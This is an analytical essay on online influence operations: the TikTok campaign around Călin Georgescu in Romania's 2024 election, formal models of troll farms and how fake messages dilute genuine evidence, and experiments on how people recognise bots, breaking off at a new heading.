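The most discussed case is Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a former senior official, ran as an independent with an ultranationalist and pro-Russian message. *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania's Far-Right Candidate* (Šlerka and Stănoiu, 2024) puts his support at about 5% in early November. On 24 November he won the first round with more than two million votes (22.94%), after declaring that he had spent nothing on his campaign.

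VIGINUM reports that he polled below 1% four weeks before the vote and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, while the pollster AtlasIntel had him at 6.2% between 15 and 20 November. His support probably rose fast in the last days, but the polls may also have missed some of his voters all along.

Georgescu campaigned almost entirely online, especially on TikTok, which has about nine million users in Romania, a country of 19 million people. On 4 December the Romanian presidency published declassified files from the security services. The domestic intelligence service, the SRI, wrote that about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu had become very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 and had done very little until 11 November.

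The campaign relied heavily on comments. Organisers told supporters to praise Georgescu under popular Romanian posts, especially those of other candidates, with particular hashtags and emoji. According to VIGINUM, the mass of comments led TikTok's recommendation system to treat his name as a rising subject and show videos about him to people who followed other topics. DFRLab found that TikTok suggested searching for his name on the account of a rival, Elena Lasconi. His campaign could therefore reach an audience she had built.

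TikTok later reported removing a network of 27,217 fake accounts run by a seller of fake engagement. The accounts posted more comments than videos and promoted the far-right party AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. It is unclear how many of them were among the SRI's 25,000. Together they had only 70,800 followers, fewer than three each on average, so they could reach almost nobody except by commenting on other people's videos.

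Many real people also took part. DFRLab examined a Telegram channel called Propagator, which opened in June 2024 and had almost 8,000 subscribers at its peak. The channel gave them more than 1,800 photos and videos of Georgescu, asked them to edit each one before posting it, and directed them to groups for each of Romania's 41 counties. Editing mattered because TikTok gives copied material less exposure. According to one message, making two posts a day and sharing them on three or four networks would take no more than 30 minutes.

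About 130 influencers, with some eight million followers in total, unknowingly helped Georgescu's campaign. They took paid work through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform, at around 78 euros for every 20,000 followers. Their videos encouraged people to vote and described an ideal president without naming one. Other accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Romania's interior ministry reported that the campaign's videos and hashtags ranked ninth in TikTok's worldwide trends.

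The businessman Bogdan Peșchir supported the campaign with money. Viewers of a TikTok livestream can send the host virtual gifts, which the host turns into cash after TikTok takes a cut of 50 to 70%. According to the SRI's files, Peșchir gave at least 381,000 dollars in gifts to influencers who backed Georgescu in the month before the vote. Case transcripts reported in Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) show him offering money and methods for moving pro-Georgescu livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings.

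DFRLab's figures give some idea of the result. Georgescu's followers rose from about 20,000 at the beginning of November to more than 540,000, although he posted 29% fewer videos than in October. The twelve most popular campaign hashtags collected 1.4 billion views. That total includes views from outside Romania and probably counts some views more than once, because one video can carry several hashtags. Views of his own videos rose by 52 million in the week beginning 18 November, or about six for every TikTok user in Romania.

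### Reasons to doubt that fake accounts won the round

The Romanian agencies published very little evidence. DFRLab wrote that they had not given concrete proof of their main allegations, and Šlerka reported that by May 2025 nobody had been able to prove the Russian involvement suggested in the files. VIGINUM concluded that the sponsor was unknown. The SRI noted that each of the 25,000 accounts had its own internet address, which made it impossible to link them as one network. Separate addresses are consistent with either a well-hidden operation or 25,000 unconnected supporters.

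Georgescu denied using troll farms and credited volunteers. TikTok also told the Romanian authorities that the activity was the work of coordinated volunteers, although it removed fake accounts as well. Organising volunteers on Telegram is legal and resembles ordinary campaigning.

DFRLab's own evidence of automation is suggestive but limited. On several randomly chosen videos, likes rose without a matching rise in views, and shares came in regular pulses. The pulses could come from software, from thousands of volunteers responding to the same Telegram message, or from an analytics service that updates its counts at fixed intervals. DFRLab did not compare the videos with those of other candidates.

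According to VIGINUM, Georgescu's follower count tripled between 10 and 24 November, roughly when the suspicious accounts were most active. Over the whole month, it grew about 27-fold. On these figures, the remaining ninefold increase came before that burst of activity or after he had won, when Romanians had a reason to look him up.

The influencer campaign may not have been Georgescu's. Romania's tax authority and journalists at Snoop found that a public relations agency, Kensington Communication, had commissioned it for the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The agency says that someone on the FameUp platform changed its hashtags without its knowledge, for example from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and verticality", and it filed a criminal complaint. FameUp denies working for Georgescu or promoting any candidate. If the agency's account is right, a rival party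 paid for some of Georgescu's publicity. The videos described a candidate without naming one, so anyone who filled the comments with a name could link the videos to that candidate.

TikTok's rules may also have helped him. Romanian officials said the platform had treated his videos as entertainment rather than political content, so they escaped limits that applied to other candidates. TikTok said it was "categorically false" that it had treated his account differently. If the officials are right, this mislabelling would have given him some of his prominence even without fake accounts.

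Many Romanians also had reasons to want an outsider. In a 2024 survey by the institute IRES that Šlerka cites, up to 90% of people aged 18 to 35 thought politicians were dishonest, and 67% were considering leaving the country. Šlerka thinks it more than likely that Georgescu succeeded mainly by uniting dissatisfied young Romanians at home and abroad. VIGINUM, which describes the manipulation in most detail, agrees that over-representation online is not enough to explain a vote.

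Georgescu's prominence probably mattered, because discontent does not explain why voters chose him over other outsiders. In a survey by the pollster Survation for the campaign group Global Witness, 73% of TikTok users aged 18 to 35 said they had seen content about him often or very often, whether or not they followed him. They were answering from memory, and people may overestimate how often they saw a surprise winner.

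Fake popularity could have put Georgescu in the run-off even if it brought him only a modest part of his vote. He finished 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, who won about 19.15%, so he would have been at risk of missing the run-off if one in six of his voters had chosen someone else or stayed at home. The published evidence is not precise enough to show whether the fake accounts gained him that many votes or a tenth as many.

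The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December after a partial recount, then annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days after the presidency published the files. It ruled that irregularities had distorted the free and fair nature of the vote, the equality of the candidates and the transparency of campaign funding. The court did not try to establish whether anyone had voted differently, because under its reasoning breaking the rules of the contest was enough. Georgescu called the decision a coup d'état, and Lasconi, who had reached the run-off against him, also condemned it.

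### The 2025 rerun and the cases still open

Georgescu appealed without success in Romania and at the European Court of Human Rights. The election authority then barred him from the May 2025 rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. George Simion, the leader of AUR, won the first round with about 41% and lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest.

Monitors found 323 suspicious accounts during the rerun. This count used different methods from the SRI's count of 25,000, so the two are not directly comparable, but it is not evidence of an operation on the earlier scale. Georgescu and Simion had together won about 37% in 2024, so the nationalist vote held up without Georgescu on the ballot. This supports the view that much of his support was genuine. The rerun is an imperfect test, however, because Simion was already well known and could also attract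 voters who were angry about the annulment.

The criminal cases have moved slowly and mostly concern matters other than fake popularity. When prosecutors first charged Peșchir in 2025, they accused him of giving 265 people about 879,500 dollars in TikTok gifts, along with smaller transfers, to influence their votes. The alleged payments ran from March 2024 to January 2025, so the total includes money sent after the vote. *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Ilie, 2026) reports that prosecutors sent him to trial on 9 October 2026 over 874 alleged acts of voter bribery. Știrile ProTV's *SURSE* (2026) adds that the indictment describes virtual gifts and cryptocurrency transfers. Prosecutors can prove bribery without showing that a fake account changed any ranking, so the trial may not settle what effect the accounts had.

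Georgescu faces a separate trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other defendants, on a charge of taking action against the constitutional order. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*, reported that on 6 August 2026 the High Court allowed the trial to go ahead. The Bucharest Court of Appeal was still hearing the case on 11 November, according to Știrile ProTV's *Călin Georgescu și Horațiu Potra ajung din nou în fața judecătorilor* (2026).

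He has also been in custody over an alleged fraud of 1.1 million euros. A lower court decided to release him, and prosecutors challenged that decision (Ciobanu, 2026, *Curtea de Apel București judecă acum contestația DIICOT*). Coșlea (2026) reported in *Călin Georgescu, zi decisivă în instanță* that the Court of Appeal was due to rule on 23 November on whether to move him to house arrest.

The European Commission opened a formal case against TikTok on 17 December 2024 over whether the company had properly assessed and reduced risks to elections under the EU's Digital Services Act. The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* reported that the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and might also use evidence from other European elections. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of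 its worldwide turnover. A separate preliminary finding against TikTok under the same law, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations, not the Romanian election.

### When attention does not turn into votes

Bots can raise a candidate's engagement numbers without reaching anyone new. *Not the Bots You Are Looking For* (Boichak et al., 2021) found that bots repeat a message more than they spread it to new audiences. If 1,000 bots whose followers are mostly other bots repost a message, its repost count rises by 1,000, but almost no additional voters see it.

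This limits fake popularity more on some platforms than on others. On TikTok, a higher count can itself bring new viewers, and comments under a rival's video reach the rival's audience directly. Studies of bots on Twitter may therefore underestimate what the same accounts could do on TikTok.

Even real attention often fails to produce support. Marianne Williamson, an author of spiritual self-help books, ran for the 2020 Democratic nomination for US president. After a televised debate in July 2019, she was the most-searched candidate on Google in almost every state. But her polling stayed at around 1%, and she withdrew in January 2020. Many people probably searched for her out of curiosity or amusement, and those planning to vote in the Democratic primaries had about twenty other candidates to choose from, several of them famous.

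People searched for Georgescu's name nearly two million times on the night of the first round, after more than two million Romanians had voted for him. Much of the country apparently found out who he was only then.

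## Why fake messages weaken genuine evidence

A voter who finds a genuine report may still discount it in case it is fake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs in response to evidence, can show how much weight the report loses.

### One report, with and without bots

Suppose a voter thinks a politician is equally likely to be corrupt or honest. Her prior, the belief she holds before seeing new evidence, is a 0.5 probability that he is corrupt. She then reads a genuine message alleging corruption. Genuine messages are right 80% of the time, so 80 in 100 allege corruption if he is corrupt and 20 in 100 do if he is honest. An allegation is therefore four times as likely if he is corrupt, and her posterior, the belief she holds after seeing the evidence, is 80/(80 + 20), or 0.80.

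Suppose a voter thinks a politician is equally likely to be corrupt or honest, and that genuine messages allege corruption 80% of the time if he is corrupt and 20% of the time if he is honest. Without bots, an allegation raises her estimate of the probability that he is corrupt from 0.50 to 0.80. If bots send a tenth of all messages and always allege corruption, 100 messages contain 82 allegations if he is corrupt (72 genuine and ten fake) and 28 if he is honest (18 genuine and ten fake). An allegation then raises her estimate only to 82/(82 + 28), or about 0.75. If bots send half of all messages, the totals are 90 and 60, and her estimate rises only to 0.60.

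| Share of messages from bots | Belief in corruption after an allegation | Belief in corruption after a message that clears him | Chance that an allegation is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0% |
| a tenth | 0.75 | 0.20 | 18% |
| half | 0.60 | 0.20 | 67% |

Even when two in three allegations are fake, an allegation is still some evidence against the politician, so a voter who ignores them all discards useful information. Messages that clear the politician are just as reliable as they would be without bots, because the bots in this example never send them.

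Bots that attack a politician can therefore help him if he is guilty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation for the liar's dividend, the support a politician keeps by calling a true story fake. It defines the dividend as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording that carries no digital signature. By this definition, the dividend for the allegations here is 0.18 when bots send a tenth of the messages and 0.67 when they send half.

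### When the voter guesses the share wrong

These posteriors are correct only if the voter knows what share of messages are fake. Suppose she assumes that half are fake when only a tenth are. After one allegation, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the politician is corrupt, when she should think 75%. The gap can widen as she reads more. After four allegations and one message that clears him, all from independent sources, she is 56% sure that he is corrupt when she should be 95% sure.

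If her guess is higher still, reading more makes her less accurate. For example, if the true share of fake messages is a tenth and she assumes more than about 60%, she will eventually become convinced that a corrupt politician is honest, because she gives little weight to each allegation but full weight to each of the less common messages that clear him.

A voter who has never heard of bots makes the opposite mistake. If bots send half the messages, she puts the probability of corruption at 0.80 after one allegation, when it should be 0.60. Even if the politician is honest, 60% of the messages about him allege corruption, so she becomes surer that he is corrupt as she reads more. She will be misled in this way whenever bots send more than 37.5% of the messages. Her mistake helps the people who run the bots, while excessive suspicion helps the politicians accused. Experiments on how people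 judge accounts give some idea of which mistake is more common.

### The troll farm model

The bots in this example follow a fixed rule, but a real operator can choose what to send and to whom. In *Troll Farms* (2024, revised May 2026), Denter and Ginzburg work out the best choice for an operator who wants a government to win re-election.

In the model, the government is either competent or incompetent, and voters initially consider the two equally likely. Each voter has a bar, which is how sure she must be that the government is competent before she will vote for it. A voter with a bar of 0.4 supports the government unless she reads something bad about it, and one with a bar of 0.6 opposes it unless she reads something good. Each voter receives a message that is more or less favourable to the government. The farm replaces some genuine messages with fakes that look the same. For each type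 of voter, it chooses what share to replace and which messages to send instead. Voters know these choices but can't tell which messages are fake.

A voter's posterior belief that the government is competent is then:

[(1 − α)f₁ + αg] ÷ [(1 − α)(f₁ + f₀) + 2αg]

Here α is the share of her messages that the farm has replaced. For the message she has read, f₁ is how likely a genuine source is to send it if the government is competent, f₀ is the same likelihood if the government is incompetent, and g is how likely the farm is to send it. The farm is equally likely to send it whether or not the government is competent, so αg adds the same amount to the message's probability in both cases. The larger αg is, the closer the posterior is to one half.

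### Attacking a government in order to protect it

The least obvious result concerns the government's own supporters. To keep their votes, the farm sends them messages against the government.

In the corruption example, suppose genuine reports are right 80% of the time and a supporter votes for the government if her belief in its competence is at least 0.4. Without a farm, one critical report lowers her belief to 0.2, and she votes against the government. If the farm replaces half of her messages with criticism, the formula gives 0.6/1.5, or exactly 0.4, after a critical message, so she still votes for the government. If she reads praise, she gives it full weight and votes the same way. The farm secures her vote without convincing her of anything, because a genuine critical report is no longer enough to change it.

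The farm does the opposite with opponents and sends them fake praise. A voter with a bar of 0.6 already votes against the government when she reads criticism, so the farm gains nothing by weakening criticism. If half of her messages are fake praise, her belief after reading praise is exactly 0.6, just enough to win her vote. When the government is incompetent, she now reads praise 60% of the time, up from 20%. Any more fake praise would push her belief after reading praise below her bar, and she would stop acting on it.

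In the basic model, the government therefore wins more votes whether or not it is competent. The formulas also imply that messages become worthless to voters. Supporters vote as they would have if they had read nothing, while opponents who change their vote have only just enough reason to do so and, on average, gain nothing from it.

Denter and Ginzburg point out that researchers have found farms run by a single operator that send messages on opposite sides of politics. The usual explanation is that such farms want to create conflict, but in Denter and Ginzburg's model, persuasion is another possible motive. The model fits the evidence only loosely, because it predicts that each side will receive attacks on its own position, while the Internet Research Agency's conservative accounts in 2016 seem to have tried to raise conservatives' interest in the election.

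### Which voters the farm targets, and what limits it

The farm sends the largest share of fakes to neutral voters. In the simplified example with two kinds of message, it replaces 20% of messages for supporters with a bar of 0.3 and for opponents with a bar of 0.7. At bars of 0.45 and 0.55 it replaces 71%, and the share approaches 100% as the bar approaches one half. A firm supporter needs only a little reassurance to ignore criticism, and a firm opponent stops acting on praise once a small share of her messages are fake. A neutral supporter would abandon the government over even mild criticism, so the farm has to make criticism nearly uninformative to her. A neutral opponent will act on praise that is only slightly informative, so the farm can send her many fakes.

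More accurate independent news can help a troll farm, because the farm imitates that news and its fakes become more persuasive when genuine reports are more reliable. In most earlier models of persuasion, voters know which messages come from the manipulator, and accurate news from other sources makes them harder to mislead.

A cap on the farm's reach can reverse this result. In the first version of the paper, Denter and Ginzburg list reasons for such a cap: some voters recognise fakes, some don't use social media, and some would leave a platform that had too many trolls. The table below applies their reasoning to the two-message example and gives the chance that an opponent with a bar of 0.6 votes for an incompetent government.

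| How often genuine reports are right | No farm | Farm can replace up to 10% of messages | Farm can replace any share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 37% | 53% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 64% |

Better journalism reduces voters' mistakes when there is no troll farm or only a small one, but increases them when the farm is unlimited. Good information therefore helps trolls only where fakes can replace a large share of what a voter reads. Bots wrote an estimated 31% of tweets about Donald Trump's first impeachment and about 17% of those about the early weeks of the full-scale war in Ukraine, according to studies that Denter and Ginzburg cite. These are shares of the tweets posted, not of the tweets that voters read.

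Under a cap, the farm also sends supporters only imitations of moderate criticism, because the most damaging criticism takes more fakes to neutralise. If each fake costs money, the farm may stop targeting the mildest opponents too. Many genuine messages already lead them to vote for the government, so replacing one of those messages gains the farm little.

Greater polarisation, meaning more voters with extreme bars and fewer moderates, limits the damage. If the opponent's bar rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in the 80% case, her chance of voting for an incompetent government falls from 60% to 36%, because the farm can send her much less fake praise before she stops acting on it. Making supporters more extreme changes nothing, since the farm already has their votes. Cautious updating, which means changing one's mind less than the evidence justifies, limits the damage in much the same way. However, extreme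 or cautious voters also respond less to genuine reports.

The farm can even improve an election result by accident. Suppose 10% of voters have a bar of 0.4, 45% have a bar of 0.6, and 45% never vote for the government. Genuine reports are right 80% of the time. Without a farm, a competent government wins 44% of the vote and loses, because voters are too sceptical to elect it on genuine reports alone. With a farm, it wins 50.5%, while an incompetent one wins 37% and still loses. This is a weak argument for tolerating farms, because a government that paid for one would have no reason to stop at this point.

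### How well the assumptions hold

The most demanding assumption is that voters know how many fakes the farm sends them and which kind. Denter and Ginzburg also consider naive voters, who don't know that the farm exists. If the farm can identify them, it sends them only praise and wins all their votes. If it can't, its best strategy is to send praise to the government's supporters as well, because naive supporters would believe fake criticism and vote against the government. Fake criticism of the farm's own side remains the best strategy only if fakes are expensive enough and naive voters are rare enough.

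The strategy also needs an audience that already believes fake accounts are smearing its side, and the farm may have to spread that belief first. A supporter who thinks that all fakes praise the government will give full weight to any criticism she reads, so the farm would lose her vote through its own fake criticism.

The model also assumes that each voter reads only one message, but most people read more, which makes fakes much less effective. In the corruption example, when bots send half of the messages, a voter who reads one message and makes the best guess is right 65% of the time. If she reads 20 independent messages, she is right about 95% of the time, because about 18 of them will be allegations if the politician is corrupt and about 12 if the politician is honest. To do this, she needs time to read 20 messages, has to know the share of bots and must find sources that have not copied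 one another.

Fake messages crowd out genuine ones even when they are only added to what a voter reads, so whether they replace genuine messages matters less than it seems. A troll farm must post one fake for every genuine message to make up half of what a voter reads, and nine to make up 90%, so the cost rises steeply. The farm can't replace everything, since voters also learn from personal experience and offline conversations. Denter and Ginzburg show that even when voters have these other sources, better online information still helps a farm with no cap on its fakes.

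The model assumes a single bot farm. Suppose instead that in the corruption example two rival groups of bots each send a quarter of the messages, one always alleging corruption and the other always clearing the politician. An allegation now raises the voter's belief that he is corrupt to 0.65, and a message that clears him lowers it to 0.35. Competition removes the bias against the politician but does not restore the lost information, since the voter still guesses right 65% of the time, as she did when one side sent half the messages.

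Rival propaganda has a different effect on people who take messages at face value. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) describes a model in which such citizens judge how strong a regime is. Each citizen receives a signal equal to the truth plus the regime's propaganda, minus its opponents' counter-propaganda, plus random error. If the two campaigns are equally strong, they cancel out and the average signal is correct. Naive citizens can therefore judge the regime's strength accurately when propaganda is balanced, but very inaccurately when one side stops.

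### Models that reach different conclusions

Posting too many fake messages can backfire. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) studies people who decide one after another whether to buy a product. Each person has a private hint about its quality and sees everyone's earlier choices, but some of the buyers are fake and always appear to buy. As in the corruption example, each "yes" becomes weaker evidence, while a "no" is as informative as before. The earlier choices can eventually outweigh anyone's private hint, and everyone afterwards copies the crowd.

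If private hints are right 80% of the time, two purchases in a row can start a rush to buy, as long as fakes make up less than about 28.6% of buyers. Above that share, it takes three. Poojary and Berry's formulas give about a 6% chance that the crowd rushes to buy a bad product when there are almost no fakes, 23% just below the threshold, and 11% just above it. Adding fakes can therefore hurt their sponsor if it pushes their share past the threshold, though in this case he still does better than with none. The farm in the *Troll Farms* model avoids this mistake because it chooses its share of fakes to suit each voter. *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents* (2024) also finds thresholds when there are two types of fake agent.

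*Creating Confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2021) models a politician who can distort what people learn, but only at a cost, and who can't commit in advance to a particular method. People understand his motives and correct for them, so their beliefs are right on average but less precise. Edmond and Lu argue that social media both improves people's information and lowers the cost of manipulation. If the cost falls far enough, the politician gains and everyone else loses. If it falls only a little, and people are well enough coordinated, manipulation backfires and he would prefer to commit in advance not to manipulate. Better information does not always help the manipulator in this model, whereas it does always help an uncapped troll farm.

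*How to model fake news* (Brody and Meier, 2018) gives more reason for hope about warning people. It treats news as a steady flow of truth mixed with random noise, and fake news as a push in one direction. It compares voters who don't know about fake news, voters who know it may be circulating but not which items are fake, and voters who can identify every fake. In one simulated referendum, a single fake story moved the voters who didn't know about fake news by just over two percentage points, enough to change the result. In a simulated election with repeated fake stories, the candidate who would otherwise have lost won in about 30% of 100,000 runs. These figures depend on settings that Brody and Meier chose for illustration.

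Voters in the second group over-corrected before any fake story appeared, but removed most of its effect once it did. Brody and Meier conclude that making voters aware of fake news may do much to counter it, but Denter and Ginzburg's model implies that awareness can allow a troll farm to neutralise genuine criticism. The difference comes mainly from how the two models treat fakes. In Brody and Meier's model, fake news adds a bias to genuine information, and a voter who knows the usual size of that bias can subtract much of it. In the troll farm model, the fake replaces the genuine message, so voters cannot recover that message by correcting for fakes. Brody and Meier's fake stories also appear at random times, whereas the farm plans around what voters know.

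A warning therefore seems most useful against a campaign that repeats one false claim to people who also see plenty of reliable news. It is less useful against flooding, and an exaggerated warning could make voters overestimate how many messages are fake, like the voter who assumed half were fake when a tenth were.

More recent work by Brody and Yuasa (2025) finds that fakes can also backfire. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* considers a reader who follows a strong honest source and a weak polluted one, and suspects neither. Suppose the honest source carries a signal of strength 1 and the polluted one 0.3, and their random errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the same rumours affect both. By the paper's formula, a false push of one unit in the polluted source moves the reader's estimate about a quarter of a unit the opposite way. When the weak source is unusually favourable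 to a candidate and the strong one is not, she attributes the difference to favourable rumours. She assumes that those rumours also flattered the candidate in the strong source, so she marks him down. Brody and Yuasa conclude that a clear, strong message is better than a denial. Fakes backfire in this way only with people who read both sources, and a single publisher can't make the sources' errors correlate.

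Distrust can also force a manipulator to be more honest. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sponsor who commissions a report to persuade a reader and can sometimes influence its contents. A higher chance of interference can leave the reader better off, because the sponsor may have to commission a more revealing report to be believed. A troll farm faces no such pressure because it has no real information to offer.

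Manipulators and readers also adapt to defences. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender addressing a public whose members can check what they hear, though checking takes effort. When checking becomes easier, the sender's best public message becomes less informative, because a bold claim would prompt more people to check it. Danenberg and Fudenberg's *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News* (2026) models users who like to share true and interesting stories but must make an effort to spot false ones. Making false stories less credible can make them more common, because users change how much attention they give to stories.

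## Mistaking real people and real evidence for bots

The calculations about discounting assume that a voter has some idea of how many messages are fake. Real voters mostly judge accounts one at a time, from a name, a picture and a few posts. Bot attribution is the judgment, right or wrong, that an account or post is automated. The voter in the county board race might mistake a bot for a neighbour and give a planted story about a bribe more weight than it deserves. She might also dismiss a real neighbour who sat through the board meeting because she thinks the account is a bot.

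### How well people spot bots

In an online experiment in September 2020, 113 Americans judged whether a human or a bot ran each of 50 Twitter profiles. Two classifiers, one of them Botometer, had estimated the probability that each account was a bot, and half of the accounts scored above 50%. The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity and the criterion separately, whereas the percentage of correct answers combines them. Sensitivity is how well someone tells bots from humans, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they answer "bot".

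Participants were only modestly able to tell bots from humans, and they leaned strongly towards answering "human". In the researchers' model, an average participant would answer "bot" about 24% of the time for the most human-like account possible and about 37% of the time for the most bot-like one. People who reported more social media experience were worse at telling the two apart, so time spent on these platforms doesn't seem to teach the skill. The study judged answers against classifiers' scores, so some of the participants' apparent mistakes may be classifier errors.

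The further an account's political views were from a participant's own, the more likely the participant was to call it a bot. Each extra standard deviation of distance had about half the effect of going from the most human-like account to the most bot-like. Liberals told bots from humans well among liberal accounts but not among conservative ones, and conservatives also did better with liberal accounts.

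*Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2020) reports that 656 people who judged 20 Twitter accounts had similar difficulty with the conservative ones. Republicans more often mistook conservative bots for people, and Democrats more often mistook conservative people for bots. Perhaps the conservative accounts were harder to classify, and each side relied on what it already thought of conservatives.

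Social media users are not normally shown a profile and asked whether it is a bot, as they are in these experiments. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a more realistic test, in which people spent five days on a purpose-built social network and listed the accounts they suspected were bots. The network had 80 bots and 225 human accounts, though only 86 of the humans took an active part. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions on subjects such as a wealth tax without setting off an automated detector.

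By the end, the participants had reported 42 of the 80 bots, and more than four in ten of the accounts they reported were human. Giving more weight to accurate reporters raised the share of correct reports to 67%, but the crowd still caught only 51% of the bots. The weighting used each person's accuracy on the same accounts, which a real platform would know only if it audited its users. Participants did not improve over the five days, and, like real users, they were not told whether their reports were right.

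Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, though only seven accounts had four reports.

### Why opponents look more like bots

The best evidence of partisan bias comes from *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse* (Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz, 2023, *Social Psychological and Personality Science*). The researchers ran four studies with 1,986 Americans in samples designed to match the US population. In the first three, Democrats and Republicans rated how likely it was that bots had produced liberal and conservative tweets.

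| Study | Tweets | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: replies to political tweets (scale 1–7) | liberal | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| | conservative | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 2: Russian and ordinary tweets (scale 1–7) | liberal | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| | conservative | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 3: tweets disputing election results (scale 0–100) | pro-Clinton, 2016 | 54 | 57 |
| | pro-Trump, 2020 | 59 | 43 |

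Higher numbers mean that people thought the tweets were more likely to come from bots. In every comparison, the opposing party gave the higher rating, although the gap for the pro-Clinton tweets was small enough to be due to chance.

For the second study, the researchers matched eight tweets from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, with eight from ordinary users on the same subjects and dates. People of both parties rated the Russian tweets almost a full point more bot-like (4.3 against 3.3), so they could tell the two kinds apart to some degree. The gap between the parties was only about 0.3 points, and this bias was the same for the Russian tweets as for the ordinary ones.

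Schweitzer and colleagues say the Russian tweets came from verified bots. But the Internet Research Agency employed people to write posts, so trolls may have written some of the tweets, in which case "human" was the correct answer. The study is better evidence of how people judge inauthentic accounts than of how they judge automated ones.

Democrats' ratings might be more accurate, since research on earlier campaigns found more bots on the conservative side, and in the first study Democrats and Republicans together rated the conservative tweets as more bot-like. But when the two parties disagree about whether the same tweet came from a bot, they cannot both be right.

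Participants in the third study saw no tweets. They imagined the thousands of posts that had called the 2016 and 2020 elections fraudulent, and said whether bots or humans had written them. Here Republicans also showed a large bias, rating posts for their own candidate 14 points less bot-like than posts for Clinton. People who attributed more of the other side's posts to bots also felt colder towards that party and rated its members as less capable of thought, but the correlations were weak (about 0.12) and don't show whether suspicion causes dislike or the reverse.

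In a smaller experiment, *Disagree?* (2021), 151 participants assessed 24 Twitter accounts, and only those more familiar with social media were more likely to judge an account to be a bot if they disagreed with it. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary (2021) leaves out this limit and says that Democratic supporters tended to suspect Republican content, and vice versa. It adds that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm what they already thought, so a better detector would not necessarily change their minds.

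Lüders, Reiss and colleagues (2024), in *Not our kind of crowd!*, first asked 452 Twitter users whom bots serve. Democrats and Republicans were equally worried about bots, but each party thought that bots mainly supported the other's goals. On a five-point scale, Republicans rated the idea that bots are made to support Democrats at 4.1, while Democrats rated it at 3.0. Democrats rated the idea that bots are made to support Republicans at 4.1, and Republicans rated it at 3.3. Each side also expected the other's voters to be more willing to help bots knowingly. A voter who believes this has a reason to suspect an opponent's post before reading it.

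### Trusting most accounts and still calling opponents bots

The general lean towards "human" seems to contradict the habit of calling opponents bots. Both appear together in the second study that Lüders and colleagues ran, in which 619 people sorted human and bot profiles. The online appendix to *Not Our Kind of Crowd!* gives the fitted models, from which it is possible to work out how often a typical participant would make each mistake:

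| Participant and account | Takes a bot for a person | Takes a person for a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, pro-Democratic account | 79% | 15% |
| Democrat, pro-Republican account | 54% | 33% |
| Republican, pro-Republican account | 67% | 22% |
| Republican, pro-Democratic account | 68% | 26% |

In every row, participants judged most bots and most people to be human. Democrats were much less inclined to judge their opponents' profiles to be human, while Republicans treated the two sides almost alike, as they did in the first two studies by Schweitzer and colleagues. The exact percentages are uncertain because the models rest on six bot profiles and six human ones, yet use about 66 observations per person for each kind of profile, which could make the estimates look more precise than they are.

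If bots are rare, even someone who tends to trust accounts will mostly label real people as bots when she suspects an account. Suppose a Democrat sees 100 pro-Republican accounts, ten of which are bots. At the rates in the table, she identifies about five of the bots and mistakes the other five for real Republicans. She also labels 30 of the 90 real people as bots, so about six in seven of the accounts she labels as bots belong to real people.

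Some of the difference between the lab and ordinary life also comes from when people judge whether an account is a bot. Participants in an experiment must judge every profile, including dull ones. On a real platform, most people probably never ask this about a pleasant or agreeable account, and the question comes up in the middle of an argument.

### What the label does to a message

In their fourth study, Schweitzer and colleagues tested how people respond when they believe that a bot wrote something. Each of 500 participants read a tweet praising a politician from the other party, either Joe Biden or the Republican senator Ted Cruz. The researchers told half of them that a human had posted it and the other half that a bot had.

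On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the message averaged 3.0 when the author was human and 1.7 when it was a bot. Since 1 is the lowest possible answer, the bot label removed nearly two-thirds of the trust above that minimum. Participants also took the bot's message less seriously (2.1 against 3.5). The effect held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology, Twitter use and dislike of the other side, so participants were not simply expressing that dislike.

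The bot label may not explain all of the distrust. People in the bot group also read how bots post identical messages at the same moment, and saw an example with the tweet repeated many times, so they may have been reacting partly to the copies. They also knew for certain that the author was a bot, whereas a user who suspects an account usually has only a hunch, which should reduce trust less. Because every tweet was an opinion from the other side, the study did not test whether people trust a factual report less, such as a first-hand account of a long queue at a polling station, or whether they are more lenient toward a bot that agrees with them.

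### Guessing how many accounts are bots

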